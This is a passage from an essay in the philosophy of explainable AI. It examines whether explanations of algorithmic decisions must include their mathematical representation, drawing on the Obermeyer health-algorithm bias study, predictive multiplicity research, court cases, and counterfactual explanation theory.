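Decision trees sort people with a series of questions such as "Is tenure above 3 years?" During training, a feature affects the choice of question only through the order in which it ranks the past employees. Any change that preserves this order, such as taking logarithms, therefore leaves the tree the same except for where the cut-points fall. Software often puts a cut-point halfway between two neighbouring values, which for A and B is 3 years, or about 2.2 years on a logarithmic scale. Nora is above both cut-points, but an applicant with 2.5 years is above only the lower one.

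Changing the units of a neural network's inputs can change the function it learns. The network could compensate by rescaling the weights on those inputs, but the usual training methods start from random weights of a standard size and take steps that aren't adjusted for the unit. This is one reason engineers usually standardise the inputs.

### What full independence would cost

Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* shows that we cannot reasonably expect a procedure to give the same answer however a situation is described, though such a procedure would be reassuring.

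Some procedures derive further conclusions from statements about probabilities. The best known is maximum entropy, which chooses the most evenly spread probabilities that fit the statements. Suppose we know nothing about an object, and our vocabulary contains only the word "colourful". Maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. Now suppose our vocabulary contains "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means having at least one of these colours. There are eight possible combinations of having or lacking each colour, and seven of them make the object colourful, so the probability rises to 7/8 even though we still know nothing about the object.

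The same thing happens when there is some information. Given that half of all birds fly, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird if the basic terms are "bird" and "fly". If the terms are "bird" and "flying bird", the probability is 2/3, because there are three possibilities instead of four: a flying bird, a bird that does not fly, and something that is not a bird.

Halpern and Koller call a translation from one vocabulary to another faithful if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and adds no logical information. A procedure is representation independent if it reaches the same conclusions under every faithful translation. Halpern and Koller prove that such a procedure, starting only from certain facts, can conclude almost nothing that does not follow by logic. If the facts settle a question, the procedure can give a probability of 1 or 0. Otherwise, it can conclude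 only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that, without any information, a procedure gives "colourful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. "Red" is a faithful translation of "colourful", so it must also have probability α, and so must "blue" and "green". If an object can have only one of the three colours, "red or blue or green" has probability 3α. But that phrase is also a faithful translation of "colourful", so its probability must be α. Since 3α equals α only when α is 0, no such procedure exists.

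By a second theorem, a representation-independent procedure cannot treat unrelated matters as independent by default. Halpern and Koller infer that a procedure that updates on new facts in the standard way cannot both be representation independent and ignore irrelevant information. For Nora, this might mean that a fact unrelated to hiring could change the conclusions about her.

In 1995, they had gone further and claimed that, under one modest extra condition, representation-independent procedures could conclude almost nothing from any starting point. The following year, Manfred Jaeger showed that this was wrong. For example, a procedure that strengthens "at least 1/4" to "at least 1/3" and otherwise follows logic is representation independent, though it is hard to see why anyone would use it.

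These theorems rule out only useful procedures that are invariant under every change of representation. They don't imply that units must matter in hiring, because they are about reasoning from stated probabilities, not about training on thousands of personnel files. Least squares, for example, draws conclusions well beyond what logic alone supports and is still invariant under changes of unit.

The effect of the vocabulary also depends on the number of records. Suppose a company estimates the chance that Nora will stay by counting past employees like her, after adding one imaginary employee for each possible outcome so that no outcome starts with a probability of zero. The company has had three employees like her, and all of them stayed. If the possible outcomes are "stayed" and "left", the estimate is 4/5, or 80 percent. If the company instead divides "left" into resignation, dismissal and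 retirement, the estimate is 4/7, or 57 percent. If there had been 300 such employees and all had stayed, the two estimates would be 99.7 and 99.0 percent. So the vocabulary matters most for applicants who resemble few people in the company's records, such as those with unusual careers.

Halpern and Koller think that the choice of vocabulary carries information about the designer's assumptions, and that some dependence on it is therefore justified. But they are uneasy about taking this too far. They imagine two agents that have different sensors but have not yet observed anything. It seems unreasonable for the two to reach different conclusions about the distance to a tree, or to change their minds if they swapped sensors.

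Their compromise is to require invariance only under translations that someone judges reasonable. We may be willing to translate "colourful" as "red or blue or green", but not "red" as "sparrow". They show how to build a procedure for a given class of translations, and one of their procedures even keeps the default assumption of independence, provided the translation does not mix separate subjects. Somebody still has to choose the class. Converting years to months surely belongs in it, but it is less clear whether a company may treat retirement and resignation as the same outcome, because that depends on what it wants to know about its employees.

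### Choosing features and leaving things out

Changing the features can also reverse the decision about Nora. If the company compares only tenure, A is nearer to her, since their tenures differ by one year and hers differs from B's by three, so the company hires her. If it compares only test scores, B is nearer and the company rejects her. The choice of unit no longer affects the result, because the company doesn't have to weigh years against points when it uses a single feature.

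Kasirzadeh (2021) points out that any list of features assumes the features exist and are relevant to the decision. Their relevance can be controversial even when they are easy to record. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report on a selective American university that uses predictive scores in admissions. Earlier research there found that removing race from the features of ranking algorithms made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit. Removing race also made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants.

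Sometimes a company can measure a feature but has no value for a particular person. Suppose the company measures tenure in months and Nora leaves the box blank. If the company fills in 36 months, the average for A and B, the nearest employee is B and it rejects her. If it guesses 48 months, the nearest is A and it hires her. *Data as a Lever* (2025) treats these as choices between "neighbouring datasets", any of which a developer could reasonably have used.

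It is harder to say what would have happened if the company had taken account of something like dignity. We can't enter Nora's dignity into the nearest-neighbour rule and recalculate the distances. If the company invented a dignity score, Kasirzadeh might reasonably reply that the score was not what she meant. Her claim that the outcome might have been different therefore has to be about a different procedure, probably one in which a person makes the decision. The university used such a procedure. Its models did not receive recommendation letters or school counsellors' reports, but the admissions officers who made the final decisions could read the letters as well as the scores.

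### Predicting costs instead of illness

The choice of target can matter even when everybody agrees about the features. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes that gave extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

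The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent of risk scores for its programme, and asked doctors to consider others with scores above the 55th percentile. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, although the algorithm did not use race as a feature.

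The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Checking the predictions only against actual costs would have revealed little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including distrust of the health system, discrimination by doctors, and poverty, which makes care harder to get even with insurance.

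To measure the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on two thirds of the data. The first predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They then looked at the top 3 percent of scores among the remaining patients.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
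|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The proportion of Black patients nearly doubled between the first target and the third. Since the groups were about the same size, at least one place in eight must have gone to a different person. But the three algorithms differed by only a few percentage points in the share of costs or illness they picked out, so a developer who compared them on accuracy might have thought the choice hardly mattered.

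In the study's best-known result, the proportion of Black patients in the top 3 percent rises from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This result comes from a separate simulation that did not change the algorithm's target. The researchers kept the original scores and replaced the healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The result is a good measure of how large the disparity was, but no hospital could have selected patients this way. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have during the year, which nobody knew when the algorithm produced its scores.

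Doctors corrected very little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled in the programme, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same features and training method but tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted costs. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

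Later research has found similar problems with targets in criminal justice. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) examine a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will reoffend. Some systems of this kind, including COMPAS, use a new arrest as a stand-in for a new crime. Singh and Castillo object that an arrest is not a conviction and that the police often arrest some groups at higher rates than others. A return to prison is also an imperfect target, because courts can be so slow that people finish one sentence and then go back to prison for a crime they committed before it began. In both health care and criminal justice, the target records what institutions did as well as how ill someone was or whether they committed a crime.

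*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes that researchers have also begun to connect the choice of target with the wider problem of equally accurate models disagreeing, as they did in the share-price forecasts.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The more the mistakes of two equally accurate models overlap, the less the models disagree. If each is wrong about 30 percent of people, they can disagree about anywhere from 0 percent of people, when they are wrong about the same ones, to 60 percent, when their mistakes never overlap. Researchers call the models within a small margin of the best accuracy a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a crime.

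Lee and colleagues compared two such models at the university. Both used the same features and method, but one learned from one year of past applications and the other from two. They were about equally accurate, yet they put 73.2 percent of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The average gap was about one and a half tenths.

The researchers then randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw for each applicant. Among applicants whose scores differed, seeing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly −0.2 to +1.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so an effect at the top of that range would still matter to them. On average, though, the models' disagreement does not seem to have changed the officers' decisions much. The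 university never used the scores as cutoffs, whereas a company that automatically rejects everyone below a certain score has nobody to keep the models' disagreement from affecting its decisions.

Singh and Castillo found less disagreement in Catalonia. They built 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on people released in 2019. Two systems picked at random agreed on about 91 percent of cases on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent, even though they gave quite different weights to the features. Most disagreements involved people close to the cutoff. Singh and Castillo suggest that their additional requirements may have helped, such as the rule that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a person's risk score.

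The university's figure counts any move between ten bands, while the Catalan systems gave only two answers and so had fewer ways to disagree. The results therefore don't show that admissions scores are more than twice as arbitrary as risk scores. The number of models also matters, because unanimity fails if even one model out of 78 gives a different answer. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes a more informative measure, which calculates how much the models conflict about each person and then reports the share of people for whom the conflict reaches a chosen level. It would matter a good deal to Nora whether one model in 78 would have selected her for the job or half of them.

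Other recent studies find similar disagreement in different settings. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that small variations in the training of medical models changed the predictions for individual patients, although overall performance did not differ by a statistically detectable amount. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), random starting weights caused the most disagreement between models. Shuffling the data or randomly switching off parts of the network during training caused less. Disagreement also varied with the task, and for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, it typically affected fewer than 20 percent of cases.

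The admissions and prison studies compared models with the same features and the same target, so they did not measure how often a decision flips when only the encoding changes. There is much less evidence about that. *Data as a Lever* describes the role of data processing as "largely overlooked", perhaps because researchers tend to use datasets that somebody else has already cleaned. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites two earlier studies as confirming that preprocessing strongly affects how many near-equal models there are and how differently they behave. Neither reports how often people's outcomes change, and Nora's example shows only that such flips are possible. A company could estimate the rate for its own applicants by recoding its records in a few reasonable ways, retraining the algorithm each time and counting the decisions that change.

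## The argument that the representation belongs in the explanation

Kasirzadeh's main argument for putting mathematics into explanations starts from reversals like Nora's. In 2019 she gave it in two sentences, one about what might have happened under a different representation and one stating the conclusion. The version below fills in the missing steps.

1. If the company had represented the decision situation differently, the outcome might have been different.
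2. If an outcome depends on something in this way, that thing is part of its explanation.
3. The representation is a mathematical structure.
4. So part of the explanation has to be in mathematical terms.

Kasirzadeh comes closest to stating the second premise when she writes that the mathematical elements "must also be manifest in the explanations" because they make up the outcome. The third premise is implicit in her description of deep learning as needing measurable quantities that correspond to whatever is significant in the real situation.

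### Would the outcome have been different?

The first premise is sometimes plainly true. The nearest-neighbour rule rejected Nora when the company counted in years and hired her when it counted in months. Changing a hospital algorithm's target from cost to illness gave at least one place in eight to a different patient. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing the format of a question about a legal text can lead a language model to a wildly different conclusion. In each case, someone can name the alternative, run it and compare the results.

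The premise is also sometimes false. If both past employees in Nora's example had stayed, the rule would have hired her whatever the unit, so someone has to check the premise for each person.

Kasirzadeh's own example, Nora's dignity, is harder to defend because it replaces the algorithm with a recruiter, which changes much more than the representation. The recruiter might know one of Nora's referees, care less about staff turnover, or be in a good mood. If the recruiter hired her, nobody could tell whether her dignity had influenced the decision.

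A fairer comparison would keep the same kind of decision-maker and vary only the information. The company could show some recruiters Nora's whole application and others only the numbers the network receives. If the first group hired her more often, the likely reason would be something the numbers left out, even if nobody could say exactly what.

### The judge and the speeding ticket

Kasirzadeh's example of a human decision-maker is the Rhode Island judge who dismissed a speeding charge because the driver was "a good man", a quality she doubts a neural network could represent. According to HuffPost's *Judge Tosses Speeding Ticket Of 96-Year-Old Man Caring For Son With Cancer*, Judge Frank Caprio praised the driver, Victor Coella, for still looking after his family in his nineties. In Kasirzadeh's account, Coella explains why he broke the limit, but HuffPost quotes him as saying "I don't drive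 that fast, Judge", which is closer to a denial. Caprio may have had some doubt about the charge, though his reported remarks are all about Coella's character.

Most of the facts that seem to have moved Caprio are easy to record. McHardy (2023), in *96-year-old man spared jail time after judge hears heartbreaking reason*, reports that Coella took his son for blood work every two weeks. A court could enter the driver's age, the passenger's illness and the purpose of the journey in separate columns. An algorithm trained on Caprio's past rulings might then have learned to dismiss charges like this one without representing goodness.

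Kasirzadeh could make a better argument from the same case. The court would have to choose the algorithm's inputs before Coella's hearing, and few designers of a system for speeding charges would think to include the health of a defendant's adult children. A judge can learn something at the hearing that nobody had foreseen and decide that it matters. Whether it can be measured has little to do with the difference. KSL's *Court flooded by people challenging 12K speed camera tickets* reports that Caprio also dismissed dozens of speed-camera tickets because the notices didn't properly identify the limit. He complained that the print on some of them was too small to read without a magnifying glass. Print size is easy to measure, but the designers of a sentencing algorithm probably wouldn't think to include it.

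A decision-maker may receive all the relevant facts and still not act on them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided a simulated war-crimes appeal. Some judges read about a defendant who deeply regretted the violence and had gone on to help lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about one who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. These details had no legal relevance, but the judges were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o, given the same materials, followed precedent and disregarded sympathy, and prompting it to imitate the judges did not work.

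GPT-4o is not the kind of system Kasirzadeh has in mind, and she could say that it lost something important when it turned the text into numbers. But law students in the same experiment also gave sympathy less weight than the judges did, and they presumably understood what remorse is. So two decision-makers can understand the same facts equally well and still differ over whether to show mercy.

Human judges do not always respond to sympathy either. In another experiment, 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5. Whether a party was, say, a paramedic or a drug dealer did not affect the decisions of the judges or GPT-5. The judges chose the legally correct state only 52 percent of the time, while GPT-5 always did.

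Kasirzadeh herself discusses the speeding case under the heading of statistics and optimisation, as an example of a different style of thinking. She borrows the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between "reckoning", the calculation that present-day algorithms do, and "judgement", which needs ethical commitment and an awareness of context. The case is relevant to whether a court should use an algorithm at all, but it doesn't support the first premise, because Caprio differs from an algorithm in too many ways for the result to be credited to the representation.

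### The electricity supply

Nora's rejection also depended on the electricity supply. If the power had failed, the algorithm would not have scored her, so by the second premise the electricity is part of the explanation. Lewis would accept this, since his whole explanation includes everything in the causal history. A maximalist who wants a shorter explanation needs a premise that includes the representation but excludes the electricity.

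One repair is to require a contrast. If Nora asks why the company rejected her rather than Aron, the explanation can leave out the electricity because it was on for both of them. But it can also leave out the representation, because the company used the same one for both, and this is a problem for the maximalist. The representation belongs in the explanation only if Nora asks why she lost under a count in years when she would have won under a count in months. She is unlikely to ask this unless somebody has already told her how the company counts.

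The maximalist could instead restrict the premise to choices that someone could reasonably have made differently. The company might have bought its electricity elsewhere, but Nora would have got the same score. Counting in months, predicting sales and keeping the human recruiter were also reasonable options, and any of them might have got her the job. This version also includes the cutoff, the number of vacancies and the random numbers that started the training, if a different choice would have got her the job. That seems right, since she would want to know about any of them.

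The word "reasonably" creates a difficulty because a restriction to reasonable choices would put a norm into the explanation. Kasirzadeh mentions evidence that norms influence people's judgements about causes, but she assigns norms to interpretation, not explanation. A company could also keep its choice of unit out of the explanation by insisting that recording tenure in months is unreasonable. The maximalist can reduce this problem by asking what competent engineers actually do. If some of them record tenure in months, then months are a reasonable alternative, even if the company disagrees.

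A third possibility is to include whatever somebody is responsible for, such as the features, the target variable, and any default settings the engineers left unchanged without thinking about them. But this would leave out some things that explain the outcome. If Nora left two jobs early to nurse her mother, her short stays are nobody's fault, but they still help explain her score. It would also let in irrelevant things, such as the electricity supply, which somebody is responsible for. Responsibility is more useful for deciding which parts of an explanation the company should have to defend.

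The restriction to reasonable alternatives is therefore the maximalist's best option, because it keeps the representation in the explanation whether or not Nora knows enough to ask about it.

### A choice and a table of numbers

The third premise is true if "representation" means the table of numbers that the algorithm receives. But the word can also mean the act of choosing what goes into the table, and the first two premises are about that choice, since it is what could have gone differently. Somebody in the personnel department decided to record tenure in years, and that decision had causes and effects like any other event.

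Philosophers who think that all explanations of events are causal can therefore accept the first two premises without giving mathematics any special role. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, describes a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske that would help them. A triggering cause makes a process happen now, and a structuring cause makes it this process rather than another. Nora's application triggered the calculation, and the company's earlier choices structured it so that an application like hers led to a rejection. Ross similarly argues that social structures can explain outcomes by acting as causal constraints. A fixed list of features constrains what can happen to any applicant.

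If the causal reading is right, the representation belongs in the explanation but the mathematics may not. A maximalist who wants to include the mathematics has to look at why somebody's choice of years led to Nora losing the job.

### Mentioning a representation and using mathematics

Suppose the company tells Nora, "We counted only your years in past jobs." This describes a mathematical choice, namely what went into the calculation, but she can understand it without mathematics. So the conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. Likewise, an insurance claim for a carpet ruined by water does not have to describe the damage in chemical terms, even though water is H₂O.

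An explanation *mentions* a representation if it identifies the choice somebody made. It *uses* mathematics if people must follow a mathematical relation to see why that choice led to the outcome. A mention is often enough. Anyone who hears that the hospital's algorithm predicted costs, and that Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, can see why Black patients had to be sicker to get a place.

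Mentioning the unit of measurement is not enough to explain Nora's reversal. "We counted your tenure in years instead of months" is true and identifies something that changed the decision, but it is baffling on its own. The company would do better to say that its rule counted a year of experience as equal to only one point on the test. Nora's experience was closer to that of the employee who stayed, but her test score was closer to that of the employee who left, so a rule that gave experience so little weight matched her with the one who left.

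This second explanation contains no symbols, but it still uses mathematics because it depends on an exchange rate between years and points. Nora can't learn from it whether she would have got the job if the company had counted in half-years. To find that out, someone has to square the differences and add them up.

Plain words can also fail because they don't pick out a single quantity. Take an applicant whose three jobs lasted 1, 1 and 10 years, at a company that wants an average of at least five. Averaging over her jobs gives 12/3 = 4 years, so the company rejects her because her jobs were "too short on average". She has spent ten of the past twelve years with one employer and may reasonably think this is absurd. If the company had instead taken each year of her career and asked how long the job she held that year lasted, the average would have been

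(1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 10 × 10) / 12 = 8.5 years,

and she would have passed easily. Both figures are averages of the lengths of her jobs, so an honest explanation has to specify what the company averaged over.

A court case in Washington depended on this kind of detail. A speed camera recorded a lawyer, Matthew Ricciardi, at 61 miles per hour where the limit was 50. The fine was $50 for driving up to 10 miles per hour over the limit and $100 for 11 to 15 over, and the city charged him $100. But the camera reported only whole numbers, and the city's log showed only that it was accurate to within one mile per hour. In *Ricciardi v. District of Columbia*, Deahl (2026), writing for the District's Court of Appeals, dismissed the ticket. The evidence showed that Ricciardi was driving at between 60 and 62, and half of that range falls below 61. The law required clear and convincing evidence, and Deahl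 held that an even chance that he was driving at 61 or more did not meet that standard.

NOTUS's *This Lawyer Spent Years Fighting His $100 D.C. Speeding Ticket* reports that Ricciardi never disputed that he may have been over the limit. The whole case depended on where the reading fell relative to the boundary between two fines, so "You were speeding" would be a poor explanation of what happened.

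The city objected that its camera might have been accurate to within half a mile per hour, or a tenth. Deahl replied that the result would be the same. If a reading falls exactly on the boundary, and the camera is as likely to read high as low, the true speed is as likely to be below the boundary as above it, whatever the size of the error. The mathematics is therefore part of the explanation and not merely a description of causes, because no improvement in the radar would change the result. A reading of 62 would have changed it, since the whole range from 61 to 63 would have been inside the higher band. A different representation might also have changed it. A camera that reported 61.4, and was accurate to a tenth, would have proved the charge.

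Ricciardi's case also shows that using mathematics doesn't require notation. "The reading was right on the line, so you were as likely to be under it as over it" fully explains why the evidence fell short, and most drivers could follow it. If "in mathematical terms" means in symbols, Kasirzadeh's conclusion is false even here. If it means that the explanation must convey a mathematical relation, the conclusion is true of Ricciardi and of Nora's reversal, but not of the hospital.

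### What the question takes for granted

A minimalist can also reply that the representation is part of the question. When Nora asks why the algorithm rejected her, she already assumes the algorithm and its way of describing people, and an answer need not repeat what she assumes.

Haslanger discusses an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel that helps to assess this reply. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. "She wrote an original and thoughtful final" is not an adequate explanation, because several students may have done that. The correct explanation is that she wrote the best final in the class. Garfinkel treats the grading curve as an unexplained presupposition of the question of why Mary, rather than another student, got the only A.

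The curve rules out nearly all the ways the grades could otherwise have been assigned. Fifty students can receive three grades in 3⁵⁰ ways, which is about 7 × 10²³. To fit the curve, the teacher has to choose one of the 50 for the A and then 24 of the other 49 for the Bs. That leaves about 3 × 10¹⁵ ways, or about one in 227 million of the original number. Haslanger argues that an adequate answer has to be sensitive to this restriction, even if the questioner never mentions it.

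If the company interviews only the ten applicants with the highest scores, telling Nora "your score was low" is inadequate for the same reason as the remark about Mary's thoughtful final. The correct explanation is "ten people scored higher." So a minimalist may be able to leave the representation out of the answer, but whoever works out the answer can't ignore it.

A more serious weakness of the reply is that people normally presuppose things they already accept, and Nora can't presuppose that the company predicts length of stay if nobody has told her. Haslanger doubts that "Why did Mary get an A?" presupposes everything Garfinkel says it does, at least in the sense theorists of language now give the word. She also notes that people often know too little about a situation to ask a good question. A chess commentator can explain how a player lost her queen without describing how bishops move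 if the audience knows the rules, but Nora has never been shown the rules the company used.

In 2021, Kasirzadeh used the idea of presupposition to defend the opposite view. She argued that feature-based explanations make sense only after somebody has made the design choices, and concluded that explanations must not leave out the design. The chess example shows why this conclusion is hasty. Losing a queen makes sense only given the rules, but the audience would soon stop listening to a commentator who recited them after every move. Kasirzadeh's point is a good reason to make sure that Nora knows how the company represented her, but not to tell the company's engineers, who already know.

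Nora can also ask why the company predicts length of stay, which makes the representation itself the thing to be explained. Haslanger observes that once we have identified a structure, we can ask why it exists rather than a different one. The answer to Nora's question is that staff turnover is expensive, which is a fact about the business and involves hardly any mathematics.

### The version that survives

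The argument holds in a narrower form. If a competent designer might well have chosen a different representation, and this would have reversed the decision, then the choice of representation helps to explain the decision. If people also need to follow a mathematical relation to see why the choice had this effect, a satisfactory explanation has to convey that relation, in words or symbols.

Nora's years and months meet both conditions. The hospital's choice of target meets only the first, for the patients whose places depended on it. Nora's dignity and Caprio's mercy meet neither, because no one can change only the representation and hold the rest of the procedure fixed. The conditions also imply that two people rejected by the same algorithm on the same day may need different explanations, one that includes the unit and one that does not. We can tell which explanation each person needs only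 by trying the alternatives.

The minimalist's best answer is to accept this version but deny that it gives the company a reason to teach Nora mathematics. If her job depended on whether the company counted in years or months, the company should fix its rule. Once reasonable recodings no longer change the result, the unit is no longer a difference-maker, and her features explain the decision without it. If people can sensibly disagree about a choice, such as whether to predict cost or illness, the company can describe it in plain words.

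On this view, Nora needs an account of how the procedure works less than she needs an assurance that somebody has tested it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* recounts a similar argument by Boris Babic of the University of Toronto. Patients take prescription drugs without understanding the biochemistry, because they trust the regulatory process the drugs have gone through.

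Even after testing, people can still disagree about how many points a year of experience should be worth, and the company can't tell Nora about that choice without giving her the number. But a minimalist can fairly point out that most job applicants would understand the sentence "we counted a year of experience as worth three points on the test."

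## The case for leaving the mathematics out

Minimalists can accept that the way the company represented Nora helped decide her case. Their strongest arguments are about what people need from an explanation. Minimalists conclude that people can understand, judge or challenge a decision without learning how the algorithm works.

### What would have changed the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved her if she had earned £45,000. The lender gives her a counterfactual explanation by telling her this. Such an explanation lists the values of some features, the score they produced, and other values that would have produced a different score if nothing else had changed.

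1. An explanation should help the decision subject to understand the decision, to contest it, and to see what she could change to get a better one.
2. A counterfactual explanation helps with all of these.
3. A company can give one without explaining the algorithm's internal logic.

If the premises are true, a good explanation can leave out the internal logic, and the mathematics with it.

The last premise is the most secure. A company can find a counterfactual by running the algorithm on altered applications until the result changes. It doesn't have to describe the millions of interacting variables that a neural network may contain, which Wachter and colleagues think would be extremely hard to convey usefully to a layperson. A counterfactual also reveals less of what the company regards as a trade secret.

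The idea of explaining decisions with counterfactuals comes partly from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition. If someone believes p only as long as q is true, then q helps explain the belief, even if the connection is silly. If a lender trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn, her star sign explains the trust. Counterfactuals are therefore good at exposing bad grounds for a decision. An applicant who learned that she would have got the loan as a Capricorn would have a strong reason to complain.

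Counterfactual explanations are less helpful to someone whose complaint is about the algorithm's target variable. A patient might learn that the hospital would have offered her extra care if she had made two more emergency visits last year. She could not tell from this that the algorithm predicted costs rather than illness, so she could not object to that choice. The hospital could also tell her that she would have received extra care if the algorithm had predicted illness. That is a counterfactual about the algorithm's design rather than about her, and a maximalist would welcome it. The counterfactual form therefore allows explanations of the design, but Wachter and colleagues exclude them by defining counterfactual explanations in terms of the values of variables.

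### The nearest alternative

Many different changes would usually have reversed a decision. Wachter and colleagues say that an ideal counterfactual alters the values as little as possible, but which counterfactual does that depends on how one measures the size of a change.

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income, in thousands of pounds, to five times the number of years she has spent in her current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 55. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and two years in her job scores 30 + 10 = 40, which is 15 short. The smallest change that would get her approved could be £15,000 more income or three more years in her job, depending on how changes in income and years are compared.

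| How to measure a change | Nearest change that gets her the loan |
|---|---|
| £1,000 counts as much as one year, and the changes add up | Three more years in her job |
| £10,000 counts as much as one year, and the changes add up | £15,000 more income |
| £1,000 counts as much as one year, and the squares of the changes add up | About £580 more income and 2.9 more years |

All three answers are true of the same rule and applicant. The choice of unit similarly affected Nora, who would have got the job with a lower test score only because the company counted her tenure in years.

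Wachter and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between possible worlds without reaching agreement. They leave the choice to each case, taking into account, for example, which features a person can change. They also think that several varied counterfactuals will often be more helpful than the nearest one. This partly resolves the difficulty, because the applicant could learn about both the income and the years. With dozens of features, though, there are far too many counterfactuals to list, so somebody still has to choose which ones to give.

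The choice of distance explains only why the applicant received one counterfactual and not another. It had no part in the lender's decision to refuse her. A maximalist might claim that this mathematics also belongs in the explanation, but it is only a reason for the lender to disclose how it picks its explanations, which is a much smaller demand than disclosing how it trained its algorithm.

The advice can also fail. Suppose the applicant finds a new job that pays £45,000. Her years in her current job drop to zero, her total is 45, and the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual was true, but it assumed that her other features would stay the same. Wachter and colleagues suggest combining changes in income with changes in career to make the alternative realistic. This requires the lender to know how income and career affect each other in life, which its formula does not contain. They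 rightly say that the lender can state what the algorithm would have done without such causal knowledge, but it needs that knowledge to give good advice.

### A few causes out of many

Tim Miller bases his case for contrastive explanations on how people ordinarily explain things to one another. *Explaining Explanations in AI* draws on his review of the social sciences to conclude that why-questions call for explanations that are contrastive, selective and interactive. People pick out a few causes that separate what happened from what they expected, and the listener can then ask for more. The argument is that explanations of algorithms should have the same form because they are also for people.

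One of Miller's examples shows that a short contrast can be more accurate than a longer list. Suppose someone believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If she learns that it has three wings, she will probably assume it lost one. If she learns that it has two, she may decide it is a fly, but she will take it for a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. It is hard to say how much her belief depends on the legs and how much on the wings, and any pair of percentages would be misleading. "It has four wings, and a fly has two" is correct and tells her what she wants to know if she was expecting a fly.

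The argument's weak point is its step from how people explain things to what explanations they should receive. Selection works well between friends because the speaker usually has no reason to mislead and the listener can interrupt. A company that selects one or two causes for a rejected applicant may have a reason to mislead, and the applicant can't interrupt a form letter. Miller can reply that this is why explanations should be interactive, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* calls on researchers to develop interactive methods that make decisions easier to contest. This reply is sound, but it also supports the maximalist, because if Nora may keep asking, someone at the company must be able to answer when she asks about the target variable.

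*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* endorses another finding of such reviews, that explanations should not be statistical. This advice suits many everyday cases but is risky for a company whose only grounds for a decision are statistical. If the company tells Nora that it rejected her because she would soon leave, it presents a prediction as a fact about her. "Most people with your work history left within two years" is more honest and just as quick to read.

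### Beliefs and aims

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, bases his argument on a comparison between algorithms and the people they replace.

1. An algorithm that takes over a person's job should meet the standards we set for the person, unless there is some reason to treat it differently.
2. To judge a person's decision, we usually ask what the person believed and wanted, not what happened in the person's brain.
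3. We can describe many algorithms in much the same way, and predict their outputs from the description.
4. So a description of this kind is often enough to judge an algorithm's decision.

Zerilli illustrates the second premise with a town council that bans tall buildings. The town could scan the councillors' brains as they voted, but it would learn more from hearing that the council wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary.

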